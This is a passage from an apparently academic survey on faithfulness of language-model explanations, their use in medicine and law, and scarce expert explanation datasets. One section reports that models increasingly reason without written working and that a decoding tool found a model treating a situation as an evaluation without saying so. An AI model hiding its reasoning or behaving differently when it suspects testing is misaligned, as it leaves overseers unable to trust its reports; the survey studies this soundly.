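3. Reading them leads to better decisions.

People often respond to an attack on one of these premises by defending another. A doctor who says that an explanation helped her verify a diagnosis is defending the second premise. An experiment on hidden hints doesn't refute her, and her experience isn't evidence for the first premise.

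### Information about the model

Observers predict a model's answers better after reading its explanations, which is the best evidence for the first premise. However, most of that gain remains when a different model wrote the explanations.

Before today's language models, Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that an explanation separate from the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. She recommended models simple enough to read directly. One of her examples uses a few rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether someone will be arrested again within two years, and it was about as accurate as a widely used commercial system.

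Rudin was mainly discussing simple models built to imitate complex ones, but her point about fidelity also applies to free text, because four sentences can't reproduce billions of weights. Her remedy, using a readable model instead, is harder to apply. She has a strong case for tasks like predicting sepsis, where a hospital could use a readable scoring rule based on a short list of measurements. But no existing readable model can take in several pages of notes and discuss the treatment options. For such tasks the choice is between a partial explanation and none, and the partial one may be accurate enough for some uses.

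Barez and colleagues have more direct evidence that a model's written reasoning differs from its computation. In one example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It wrongly writes that the longest side is 16 cm, but a few lines later uses 13 and gets the correct perimeter of 30 cm. Using 16 would have given 33 cm, so the model must have corrected the mistake without writing the correction down.

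They suggest that the cause lies in how these networks work. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes information along many paths at once, whereas a chain of thought presents one step after another. A short text will therefore describe at most some of the paths. They acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from small models.

Another argument from Barez and colleagues is weaker. If a model explains that the square root of 144 is 12, and an experimenter deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12", the model still answers 12. They conclude that the model was not relying on that step. But they also argue that a model may recall the fact, calculate it and match it to similar problems at the same time. If so, a step can contribute without being necessary, as with the rule for pancreatitis.

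The word "faithful" also causes trouble here. Barez and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- Its reasoning is sound by the standards of the subject.
- Its steps affect the answer, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the conclusion.
- It includes all the relevant causes.

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition does not require soundness. An accurate report that the document classifier relied on the word "Posting" would be faithful by their definition but not by the stricter one. The stricter definition suits someone who wants to know whether to trust a decision, but it poorly suits someone looking for faults, who most needs an accurate report of the bad reason.

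The critics disagree most with Zaman and Srivastava about the condition that an explanation include all the causes. Zaman and Srivastava distinguish incomplete explanations from unfaithful ones. But Barez and colleagues don't require an explanation to match the internal computation fully, and they accept that an incomplete chain can give enough insight for a particular task. They also recommend that people keep using chains of thought to communicate, as long as nobody treats them as sufficient evidence without further checks. Both groups want researchers to test whether the written steps affect the answer.

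Their titles therefore make them sound further apart than they are. The remaining dispute is over how much an explanation may omit, and that depends on what is left out. Someone checking a bill doesn't care about a missing lookup table, but the rejected candidate in Matton and colleagues' nursing example would care a great deal that the explanations never mentioned gender.

### Checking the justification

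A written explanation can help an expert check a model's decision even if it doesn't describe how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues describe this view fairly, although they don't share it. Suppose a model reaches the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but it still helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis. Similarly, a lawyer can look up a precedent the model cites and decide whether it supports the argument, regardless of how the model found it.

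Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam (2021) thought explanations could help developers audit a medical model, but advised against relying on them for individual patients. Their paper, *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, mainly concerned methods such as heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. A heat map may highlight one area of a chest X-ray without showing what in that area mattered, and doctors tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have found important. The researchers recommended thorough testing on varied groups of patients instead, and pointed out that doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands.

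A free-text explanation can name a specific finding for the reader to check. A doctor who reads "the left lower lobe is opaque" can look at the image and see whether it is. But naming a finding doesn't prove that the model used it, so the explanation is enough only for readers who want a justification of the decision, not for those who want to know how the model reached it.

The comparison with drugs also has a limit. A trial measures how often a treatment works across a group, and testing a model measures how often it is right, but neither identifies the particular patients for whom the treatment or model will fail. A doctor who finds a false statement in an explanation learns at least something about the case in front of her, so testing and explanation can complement each other.

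A more serious problem for the second premise is that an explanation can be accurate but leave out relevant facts. Suppose an explanation of a high-risk sepsis prediction correctly cites a fever and a fast pulse, but omits that the patient has just run up four flights of stairs on a hot day. A doctor could verify every sentence and still be misled. To find the omission, she would have to go back to the record, which is much of the work the explanation was supposed to save. She could instead ask the model for the best case against its own answer, which helps if the model has the relevant fact and she has the time.

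### What the law asks for

Written reasons have a long history in law, and they aren't expected to describe what happens in a judge's brain. The sociologist Elena Esposito (2022) builds on this in *Transparency versus Explanation*. She argues that people explain themselves without revealing their neural connections, and that an algorithm likewise need not disclose its operations but must provide a reformulation that makes sense to the person asking. She worries that if legal AI gives explanations that are too precise, lawyers could have less room to interpret and contest a decision.

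A checkable justification works well when the question is whether a decision is defensible. An appeal court can overturn a judgment whose reasons are bad, whatever the judge was thinking. It works less well when the law forbids basing a decision on a particular factor. If an employer rejects someone because of their gender, a sound argument about their experience doesn't make the rejection lawful. In such cases a court wants to know what produced the decision, which a checkable justification may hide.

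On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must explain to a person affected by an automated decision (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

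The Court held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the customer's data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

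So the Court did not require a full account of how the system works, which is consistent with Esposito's view. But the words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that is merely convincing, and information about how different data would change the result is a guide to the system's behaviour. A lender using a language model to score customers could not safely satisfy this duty by having the model write a persuasive letter. It would first need to check that the reasons in the letter affected the score, for example by changing the customer's income and running the model again.

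The duty applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it may not cover a doctor who reads a model's advice and then makes her own decision. The EU's AI Act separately gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision, but the Act does not specify how closely the explanation must follow the model's computation.

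### Whether readers decide better

The third premise is about people, and a simple calculation shows why the usual evidence for it can mislead. Suppose a doctor faces yes-or-no questions and either accepts the model's answer or chooses the other one. Let $a$ be the share of the model's answers that are right, $r$ the share of right answers she accepts, and $w$ the share of wrong answers she accepts. Her own accuracy is then

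$$a\,r + (1-a)(1-w)$$

Now suppose the explanations are persuasive but give her little information about which answers are right. They raise $r$ from 0.85 to 0.95 and $w$ from 0.60 to 0.85.

| Model's accuracy | Doctor's accuracy without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 79% |
| 60% | 67% | 63% |

With the better model, explanations appear to improve her decisions. Yet she now catches only 15% of the model's mistakes, down from 40%, and she would do better still by accepting every answer unread. If a study reports only average accuracy, readers can't distinguish this improvement from real understanding, so the study also has to report results separately for cases where the model is wrong.

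*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness — Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Chenglei Si, Navita Goyal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT's explanations help people check factual claims. Eighty crowd workers used either the explanations or passages from a search system. They were about equally accurate with either, and faster with the explanations. But when an explanation was wrong, they tended to believe it. Showing them one argument for the claim and one against reduced this problem, though they still did no better than people who read the passages. Giving them explanations and passages together brought no clear benefit either.

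Length may be part of the problem. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers, Heliodoro Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people who read models' standard explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's confidence in its answer, readers judged the answers' accuracy better. This supports a modest version of the third premise, since an explanation can help people by showing how uncertain the model is, even if it gives no insight into the reasons for its answer.

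Explanations can mislead specialists too. In *Fool Me Once?*, Maxime Kayser, Bayar Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners who examined chest X-rays with an AI system's advice. Some saw free-text explanations, some saw heat maps and some saw both. The free text led to significant over-reliance, which was smaller when a heat map accompanied it. The explanations' usefulness depended on whether they were factually correct and whether their correctness matched that of the advice. An explanation that uses true statements to support a wrong diagnosis is harmful by this standard.

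Even an explanation that exposes a bad reason may go unused. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the predictions came with heat maps that could have revealed the bias, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. Free text might have made the bad reason easier to notice, since "this patient is over 80" is clearer than a coloured patch, but only if the model had stated that reason.

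None of these studies tested lawyers, and the models they used are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should raise readers' average accuracy. But the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch, because readers who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

### Five doctors and ten lay readers

The last experiment by Afolabi and colleagues compares doctors with the public directly. They took 30 questions from a medical forum on Reddit and had ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 answer each one briefly. Five doctors and ten lay people rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. These are the average ratings:

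| Raters | Criterion | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | Logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Doctors | Medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Doctors | Completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Doctors | Potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people | Trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people | Ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
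| Lay people | Actionability (clear steps to take) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that doctors rated the models differently while lay people rated them much alike. The lay ratings for trust fit this conclusion, with averages only 0.15 points apart. But the lay ratings for actionability differ by 0.71 points, more than the doctors' ratings for accuracy (0.54), and both sets of ratings rank the models in the same order. Lay people noticed a difference but trusted the weaker answers only slightly less.

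The doctors also gave the models almost identical ratings for logical consistency. Similarly, the raters in ExplainCPE found that GPT-4's and ChatGPT's explanations supported their answers equally well. In both studies, the models differed on the points that require medical knowledge to judge.

The ratings of individual answers support this. Lay people tended to trust ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers more when doctors found them more logical, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.45. Trust correlated with medical accuracy for Gemini (0.47), but hardly at all for Claude (0.12) or ChatGPT (0.03). Lay people also found ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers harder to understand. Each correlation is based on 30 answers. Of the 45 correlations Afolabi and colleagues calculated, eight were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about two. Some of these relationships are therefore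 probably real, but any single one could be due to chance.

This experiment is only indirect evidence about explanations. The models were giving advice and were prompted to leave out unnecessary details. The survey defined trustworthiness for lay readers as whether an answer sounds reliable and believable, which is close to plausibility. Afolabi and colleagues say the doctors' ratings assess faithfulness, but the doctors saw only the question and the answers, so they could not have judged faithfulness. No one had to make a decision, either. The results do suggest that the second premise depends on the reader being a specialist, because a lay reader can assess the logic of an answer and still have little idea whether it is medically right.

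### When the model doesn't write its reasoning down

Defenders of the first premise also argue that a model may need to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard enough problem. The text is then part of the computation, so someone who reads it sees at least some of what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues take this argument seriously too.

This argument now covers fewer tasks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening. One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models had managed problems of at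 most about 6 minutes. American medical licensing exams allow about a minute and a half per question. Times for medicine and mathematics aren't strictly comparable, but a current model may well be able to answer such a medical question without writing anything down. If it can, the need for working is no longer a reason to assume that its answer came from the chain of thought it wrote.

The interpretability team at Anthropic, which makes Claude, has the same concern. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that more of a model's thinking may take place internally, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team therefore wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly.

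Anthropic researchers had already built a tool that puts this activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from an activation, the long list of numbers that represents the model's state at one point in its work. One language model, the verbaliser, turns the activation $h$ into a short text. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the numbers from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the result as close as possible to the original:

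$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{text} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h} \approx h$$

If the numbers can be recovered from the text, the text must contain much of their information. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found signs that the model was treating a situation as an evaluation when its output did not mention this, so readers could not have learned it from the model's own explanations.

However, the training does not explicitly reward texts that are faithful or easy to interpret. It could in principle produce wording that means one thing to the reconstructor and another to a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. The text also describes what the activation contains, but the model's answer may not depend on all of it, so these explanations need the same kind of causal test as any others. A hospital that uses a commercial model over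 the internet usually can't see the activations anyway.

No one can currently give a complete account of a model's computation as an alternative to a written explanation. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work, towards research that can help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). People who use language models for expert work therefore have to choose among partial accounts.

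For the antiemetic question, a decoded activation might refer to the patient's age just before GPT-4 ruled out metoclopramide. That would make GPT-4's stated reason more believable as an explanation of how it reached its decision, but it wouldn't make the reason more medically sound.

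## Why explanation data are scarce and what the scarcity prevents

An evaluator needs a specialist, or a text that a specialist has written or approved, to judge whether a model's reasons are professionally sound. Such texts are rare in most professions, and even rarer in languages other than English.

### What exists

In 2021 Wiegreffe and Marasović found 65 datasets of human explanations. As far as they knew, all were in English except SCAT, a machine translation dataset in which experts highlighted parts of the text. Of the 65 datasets, 27 contained free-text explanations. Crowd workers, students or the researchers had written most of these explanations, and programs had gathered the rest from existing sources. The review lists no expert annotators for these 27 datasets. The closest to professional material was PubHealth, which contains automatically collected explanations for 11,832 health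 claims.

More professional material has appeared since. In Indian law, *Legal Judgment Reimagined* (Nigam, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) released PredEx, and *PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) added a smaller set on criminal statutes. *MedExpQA* (Alonso, Oronoz and Agerri, 2024) turned CasiMedicos, a collection of Spanish doctors' commentaries on medical exams, into a benchmark in four languages. *CasiMedicos-Arg* (Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues, 2024) then marked the arguments in those commentaries. The newest set, from *Labadain-MedQA* (de Jesus and Nunes, 2026), is in Tetun, an official language of Timor-Leste.

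| Dataset | Language | Field | Size | Author of the explanations | Method of collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainCPE | Chinese | Pharmacy | 7,556 questions | Official solutions for the 189 test questions, websites and exercise books for most others | Copied from those sources |
| CasiMedicos, MedExpQA | Spanish, translated into English, French and Italian | Medicine | 622 questions | Volunteer doctors | Downloaded from the doctors' website |
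| CasiMedicos-Arg | The same four | Medicine | 558 of those questions | The same doctors | Annotators marked claims, premises and their links |
| MedMCQA | English | Medicine | About 194,000 questions | Websites and books | Copied from those sources |
| JAMA and Medbullets cases | English | Medicine | 1,832 questions | Experts for a journal and a study website | Copied from those sources |
| MedExQA | English | Five health specialities | 965 questions | Two versions per question | Human checkers reviewed both |
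| PredEx | English | Indian appeals | 15,222 judgments | Judges | Law students extracted passages |
| PROSLEX | English | Indian criminal law | 1,623 judgments | Legal experts | Experts highlighted 7,450 passages |
| Labadain-MedQA | Tetun | Medicine | 39,077 question-answer pairs, 325 exam questions | None for the exam answers | A language model translated English data |

Medical explanations in English lack quality more than quantity. MedMCQA is very large, but Sviridova and colleagues point out that researchers hesitate to use the long answers in such collections as a standard, because doctors did not write them for that purpose.

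Outside English, only the Chinese and Spanish sets in the table contain original free-text explanations from specialists, and both depend on examinations. The shortage is worse in law. Nigam and colleagues compare PredEx with earlier collections of court cases, including French, Chinese, Hindi and Portuguese ones. Those four contain more than 3.1 million cases in total, but none has any documents annotated by a person.

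The language gap has narrowed faster for hate speech. *MFTCXplain* (2025) lists datasets of highlighted evidence in Vietnamese, Brazilian Portuguese, Persian and mixtures of English with Tamil or Kannada, and *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds Hindi and Telugu. These datasets came sooner than medical or legal ones, probably because any careful native speaker can highlight an insult.

### The Spanish residency examination

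Every year Spain's Ministry of Health publishes the MIR, the exam doctors take to enter specialist training, with the correct options but no explanations. CasiMedicos, a community of medical professionals, writes commentaries for free to help future candidates. For *Explanatory Argument Extraction of Correct Answers in Resident Medical Exams*, Goenaga, Atutxa and colleagues (2023) downloaded 1,561 questions with commentaries from exams between 2011 and 2022 and kept the 575 that describe a patient.

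The later version that Alonso and colleagues used has 622 questions, with 434 for training, 63 for validation and 125 for testing. The English, French and Italian versions are machine translations that people revised.

The commentaries read like a tutor talking to a student. In one question, a 30-year-old man has raised purple spots on his shins and blood in his urine, and the candidate must find the false statement about his probable kidney disease. The doctor writing the commentary goes through all five options, admits to having doubted one before checking the literature, and dismisses an exception because rare cases don't come up in the exam. A model that gave the same medical explanation without the doubts and exam tactics would score lower on measures of word overlap with the commentary.

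The commentaries also vary in how much they cover. Their English versions range from 4 to 784 tokens (words or pieces of words) and average 139. Only 26.7% of the commentaries discuss every option, and some do not explain the correct one.

Alonso and colleagues gave models the commentaries as extra input, to see how well a model could answer with access to expert reasoning, and scored only the chosen option. The benchmark supplies reference explanations, but its main results therefore don't measure how well models explain.

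Sviridova and colleagues marked the premises and claims in the doctors' arguments, and which statements support or attack others. A premise is an observed fact about the patient, and a claim is a conclusion or a piece of general medical knowledge. In one eye injury case, a doctor says it is tempting to blame a muscle trapped in a fracture, then attacks that answer because a trapped muscle does not automatically stop working.

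The dataset excludes 64 of the 622 original cases. Some had no explanation. In others, the question asks which diagnosis or treatment is wrong, so the doctor's evidence counts against the "correct" answer. The remaining 558 cases contain 5,021 claims and 2,313 premises, connected by 2,431 supporting links and 1,106 attacking links.

Most of the premises are in the exam questions. The doctors' explanations contain 3,003 claims but only 470 premises, or less than one premise per explanation. Doctors often write that the symptoms fit the diagnosis and leave the reader to look back at the case for the details. An evaluation that rewards explanations for citing details of the patient would therefore give many of these human-written reference explanations lower scores.

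The annotators were English speakers, so they worked on the English translation. A program copied their labels to the Spanish original and the French and Italian versions by matching words, and native speakers corrected the result. On 100 cases, the annotators' word-by-word agreement was high, with an F1 of 0.92 for claims and 0.89 for premises. It fell to 0.77 and 0.66 when whole passages had to match.

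Sviridova and colleagues regret that they had native speakers for only a few related languages and that their dataset is small. Translation added no new medical cases, since all four language versions contain the same 558.

### Indian judgments and Tetun medicine

PredEx is far bigger, partly because its annotators did not have to write anything themselves. Between April 2022 and October 2023, ten law students each read about 30 judgments a week and copied out the passages that contained the judge's reasoning. They were told to add no analysis of their own. These passages are extracted evidence, although Nigam and colleagues call them explanations.

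When Nair and Anish calculated ROUGE scores on PredEx, they compared a model's short, structured account with a judge's own sentences.

PROSLEX links facts to laws. For example, in a case where three men attacked a landowner with axes and part of a plough, the experts highlighted the description of the assault and attached the section on murder. Two postgraduates annotated each case, and a senior expert decided when their highlighted passages had a ROUGE-L score below 0.75 against each other, which happened in about 37% of cases. People often disagree even when they only have to choose passages from the same text.

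Legal data also go out of date. PROSLEX covers seven sections of the Indian Penal Code, which a new code replaced for offences committed from July 2024. The new code numbers its sections differently, though the reasoning about murder may still apply.

Labadain-MedQA shows how little medical data some languages have to start from. Health questions make up 28% of what people ask Labadain Chat, a Tetun chatbot. To train models for such questions, de Jesus and Nunes had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate English flashcards and patient information. For testing, they translated 325 questions from American licensing exams. The test questions come with options and answers but no reasons for the answers, and the researchers scored models only on accuracy. The dataset can therefore be used to test whether a model picks the right option in Tetun, but not to judge the quality of its explanation.

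### Why there is so little

The obvious cause of the scarcity is the cost of specialists' time. Adhikary and colleagues paid 94 rupees (roughly one US dollar) for each judgment annotated, so their budget of about 152,562 rupees covered only 1,623 of the 33,546 available. Annotating all of them at that rate would have cost about 3.15 million rupees, 20 times their budget but still small by the standards of AI research.

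Money doesn't help if qualified experts are hard to find. *HealMed* (2026), a medical benchmark in nine languages, took 23 physicians and other medical experts two years, even though they only reviewed translations. *Med-CoReasoner* (2026) had two bilingual experts review each translated item in six languages, but only one for Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak.

Licensing restrictions keep some of the best material from being released. Goenaga and colleagues also collected commentaries from MIR Asturias, a private academy that prepares candidates for the Spanish exam. Specialist doctors had written them to a consistent structure, and 778 covered questions about a patient, more than CasiMedicos had. The researchers repeatedly asked for permission to share them, even for research only, but did not get it, so they could release only the volunteers' less orderly commentaries.

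Privacy is also a reason for researchers to use exam questions and court judgments. Exam patients are invented and court judgments are public, so anyone can publish explanations of them. Hospital notes may contain better examples of how doctors justify decisions, but they are about real patients. None of these studies measures how much data is unavailable because of privacy rules, so it is unclear how much those rules contribute to the scarcity.

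That leaves exams, and most exam boards publish answers without reasons:

- **Japan:** *JMed48k* (2026) has 48,862 official questions from 11 health professions, with official answers.
- **Taiwan:** Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *EMPEC*, collected 157,803 questions from 20 health professions.
- **Poland:** *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) added over 15,000 questions by extracting them and their answer keys from published files.
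- **France:** *MediQAl* (2025) took practice questions from websites and forums, and records the correct answer for each.

A rule that protects the quality of a dataset can also make explanations scarcer. The *EuropeMedQA Study Protocol* (2026) accepts questions only from governments and official regulators and excludes schools that prepare doctors for exams. The rule is sensible for a test of answers, but schools like MIR Asturias are among the few places that pay specialists to explain in writing why an answer is right.

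### The argument from scarcity

Li and colleagues write that the lack of suitable datasets has prevented a full understanding of how well models explain themselves. Their argument can be put like this:

- An evaluator needs reference explanations from the same profession and country to score an explanation.
- A model judge can take the place of a reference only after someone has checked it against local specialists.
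- Data from elsewhere will not do, because professional knowledge differs between countries.

If all of this is true, nobody can evaluate explanations in most languages and professions until local specialists have written or rated some.

Knowledge differs between countries, so Indian criminal cases would not be suitable for checking a model's account of French law. In medicine, Luo and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 75% of their Taiwanese questions correctly, but 50% of those for practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine. Qwen 1.5, a Chinese model, scored 12 points lower than GPT-4 overall but 13 points higher on the traditional medicine questions. The researchers had also removed exam subjects such as pharmacy regulations because they apply only locally. That is reasonable for a general test of medical knowledge, but pharmacists in Taiwan have to follow those regulations.

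The rule about metoclopramide may also be local, and the official solution gives no source for it. Chinese package inserts generally list the drug as contraindicated for breast cancer patients who are vomiting because of chemotherapy or radiotherapy. American prescribing information does not list breast cancer as a contraindication, although it warns that the drug raises prolactin. Inserts vary by manufacturer and change over time, so an evaluator should check the current ones. If the difference still holds, an American pharmacist could reasonably reject the Chinese reference explanation, and a model that learned mainly from English text could miss the rule even if its reasoning was sound.

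Local calibration is also needed, but it takes less work than the argument suggests. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, how often a model judge accepts bad explanations. It needs about 96 bad explanations. If a quarter of all explanations are bad, specialists have to rate about 385 to find them, which would take about 48 hours at the pace of the raters Zhou and colleagues timed.

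A method from Li and Huai (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, shows that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. A model scores how important each word of a question was to its answer, and the method keeps the words above a threshold. For $n$ calibration questions, people have marked the words that matter. Let $\lambda$ be a setting that lowers the threshold as it rises, and $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ the average share of the human-marked words that the method misses. Li and Huai choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

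$$\hat{R}(\lambda) \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

On a new question, the method will then miss at most a share $\alpha$ of the marked words on average. It needs at least 19 calibration questions to guarantee $\alpha = 0.05$, because with fewer the right-hand side is negative. With 130 questions, about the number in Li and Huai's split of MedExpQA, the correction is tiny.

The guarantee holds only if the new question could have come from the same source as the calibration set. Calibrating on Spanish exam questions therefore guarantees nothing for questions about Chinese pharmacy or real patients. Li and Huai tested the method on only two datasets, MedMCQA and MedExpQA, and acknowledge that it still needs testing in fields such as law. They also set $\alpha$ to 0.45 and 0.8, so the guarantee allows the method to miss nearly half of the marked words at the first setting and most of them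 at the second.

### How much 189 questions can show

Small datasets also make results imprecise. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

GPT-4 answered 75.7% of ExplainCPE's 189 test questions correctly, with a margin of error of 6.1 points, so its plausible range is about 70% to 82%. ChatGPT scored 54.5%, with a range of about 47% to 62%. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT failed the exam, since its score on these questions was below the 60% pass mark. But its range includes the pass mark, so it might have passed with other questions of the same kind.

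Comparing two models takes more data. To tell accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart at the usual 5% significance level, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each model must answer about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

questions. For 75% and 80%, this comes to about 1,090. With 189 questions, the chance of detecting that difference is only about 21%.

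| Test set | Questions | Margin at 75% accuracy | Smallest gain over 75% with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedExpQA | 125 | 7.6 points | 13.5 points |
| ExplainCPE | 189 | 6.2 points | 11.3 points |
| Labadain-MedQA | 325 | 4.7 points | 8.8 points |
| EMPEC (answers only) | 8,000 | 0.9 points | 1.9 points |

The formula assumes that the two models answer different questions. Usually they answer the same ones, which allows a paired test that counts only the questions on which one model is right and the other wrong. If that happens on 15% of questions, about 470 questions are enough to distinguish 75% accuracy from 80%; if it happens on 25%, about 780 are needed. Researchers who publish each model's answer to each question make this better test possible without collecting more data.

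De Jesus and Nunes report that training on their Tetun data improved the best version of Gemma 4 12B by about 10%, from 180 to 198 correct answers on 325 questions. This difference would not be statistically significant in an unpaired test. It would be significant in a paired test only if just one of the two versions was right on fewer than about 84 questions, and the researchers do not report that number.

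These figures are for answers, and samples of explanations are usually even smaller because people have to rate them. If ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a quarter-point difference between two models takes about 250 rated explanations per model. With 25 per model, as in Nair and Anish's study, a comparison would reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more.

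### Translating what exists

Researchers most often work around the shortage by translating datasets. For *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), a study of explanations in five languages, researchers had to machine-translate e-SNLI and two other English datasets. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) describes GlobMed, a collection with over 800,000 machine-translated entries in 20 languages. Experts checked samples of these entries.

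Correcting a machine translation can change results even when the translation is already good. *HealMed*'s experts gave the original machine translations more than 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness, but their corrections shifted models' accuracy on exam-style questions by an average of 4.9 points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu.

Those averages ignore whether accuracy went up or down, so random variation between runs will have inflated them. The English control changed by only 0.2 points, but rises and falls can cancel out in that figure. The shifts in the other five languages were smaller, which suggests that translation had some real effect, although models may also be less consistent in languages they know less well.

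A model judge scored the answers to open-ended questions. Scores were lower with the corrected text in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset, though the differences were small, at most 0.15 points on a five-point scale. *HealMed* raises the possibility that the judge scores the literal wording of machine translation higher than natural prose. A similar bias could affect the scores given to explanations.

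Two health professionals rated 100 Tetun texts without knowing whether a machine or a human had translated them. For medical accuracy, they gave the machine translations 4.18 out of 5 and a human translator's work 4.53. The full training set contains about 78,000 texts, so about 99.9% of it has not been checked.

Bilingual specialists are therefore still needed, though for less time than writing from scratch would take. In *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering*, Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate the CasiMedicos questions into Basque and Kazakh. Native speakers revised the translations and found only minor errors in medical abbreviations. But even a perfect Kazakh translation of a Spanish exam tests medicine as practised in Spain, so someone who knows the local rules has to find the questions whose answers should change.

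### Having models write the explanations

A model could also write the missing explanations. *CURE-Med* (2026) has a model write medical exam questions in 13 languages, including Amharic and Yoruba, and the same method would work for explanations. However, the model must base every question on MedlinePlus, a US government health website, so the medical content in every language comes from one country.

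Letting the model search for local sources may not solve this. When Yeginbergen and colleagues searched the web for evidence, under 20% of the English documents came from well-known sources such as PubMed and Wikipedia, compared with below 0.03% for the other languages.

Unchecked explanations also contain errors that are easy to miss when there are many explanations. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe a dataset that reused e-SNLI's explanations after replacing the first sentence of each pair with a photograph. The people who wrote the second sentences had never seen the photographs, so many labels and explanations no longer fitted. Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend that people edit automatically produced drafts, or at least judge them.

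Having specialists edit explanations drafted by a model is a sensible compromise, but they may overlook what a draft leaves out, as they may have done with T-FIX's list of criteria. A small set of explanations that specialists write from scratch would show how often this happens. Without such a set, an evaluation would mostly measure how closely one model's explanations resemble another's.

### Testing without references

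Some tests need no reference explanations. A researcher can plant a hint, remove a finding or change a detail using only questions, which are plentiful. Ji and colleagues ran their hint tests mostly on Chinese exam questions, and Japan's 48,862 official questions would allow the same tests in Japanese. The scarcity of explanations therefore prevents researchers from scoring whether a model's reasons are professionally right, but not from testing whether those reasons drove the answer or help to predict the model's next answer.

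These tests need human data other than written explanations. Hint tests are easiest to interpret with a reliable answer key, but published labels can be badly wrong, as the European Court cases show. Tests that change a patient's details need a specialist to choose changes that matter and rule out combinations of details that no real patient could have. A dozen good cases may take the specialist an hour.

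The tester can't know that the metoclopramide answer should depend on the patient's cancer and not her age without the rule that applies where the pharmacist works. One line of a package insert can supply that rule for every question about the drug, which is much cheaper than paying an expert to write a paragraph for each question.

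## Explaining decisions in a different language from the input

The people who check a model's decisions often can't read the language its users write in. For example, a bank's model may receive a complaint in Hindi, decide how to handle it, and explain the decision in English to a support team.

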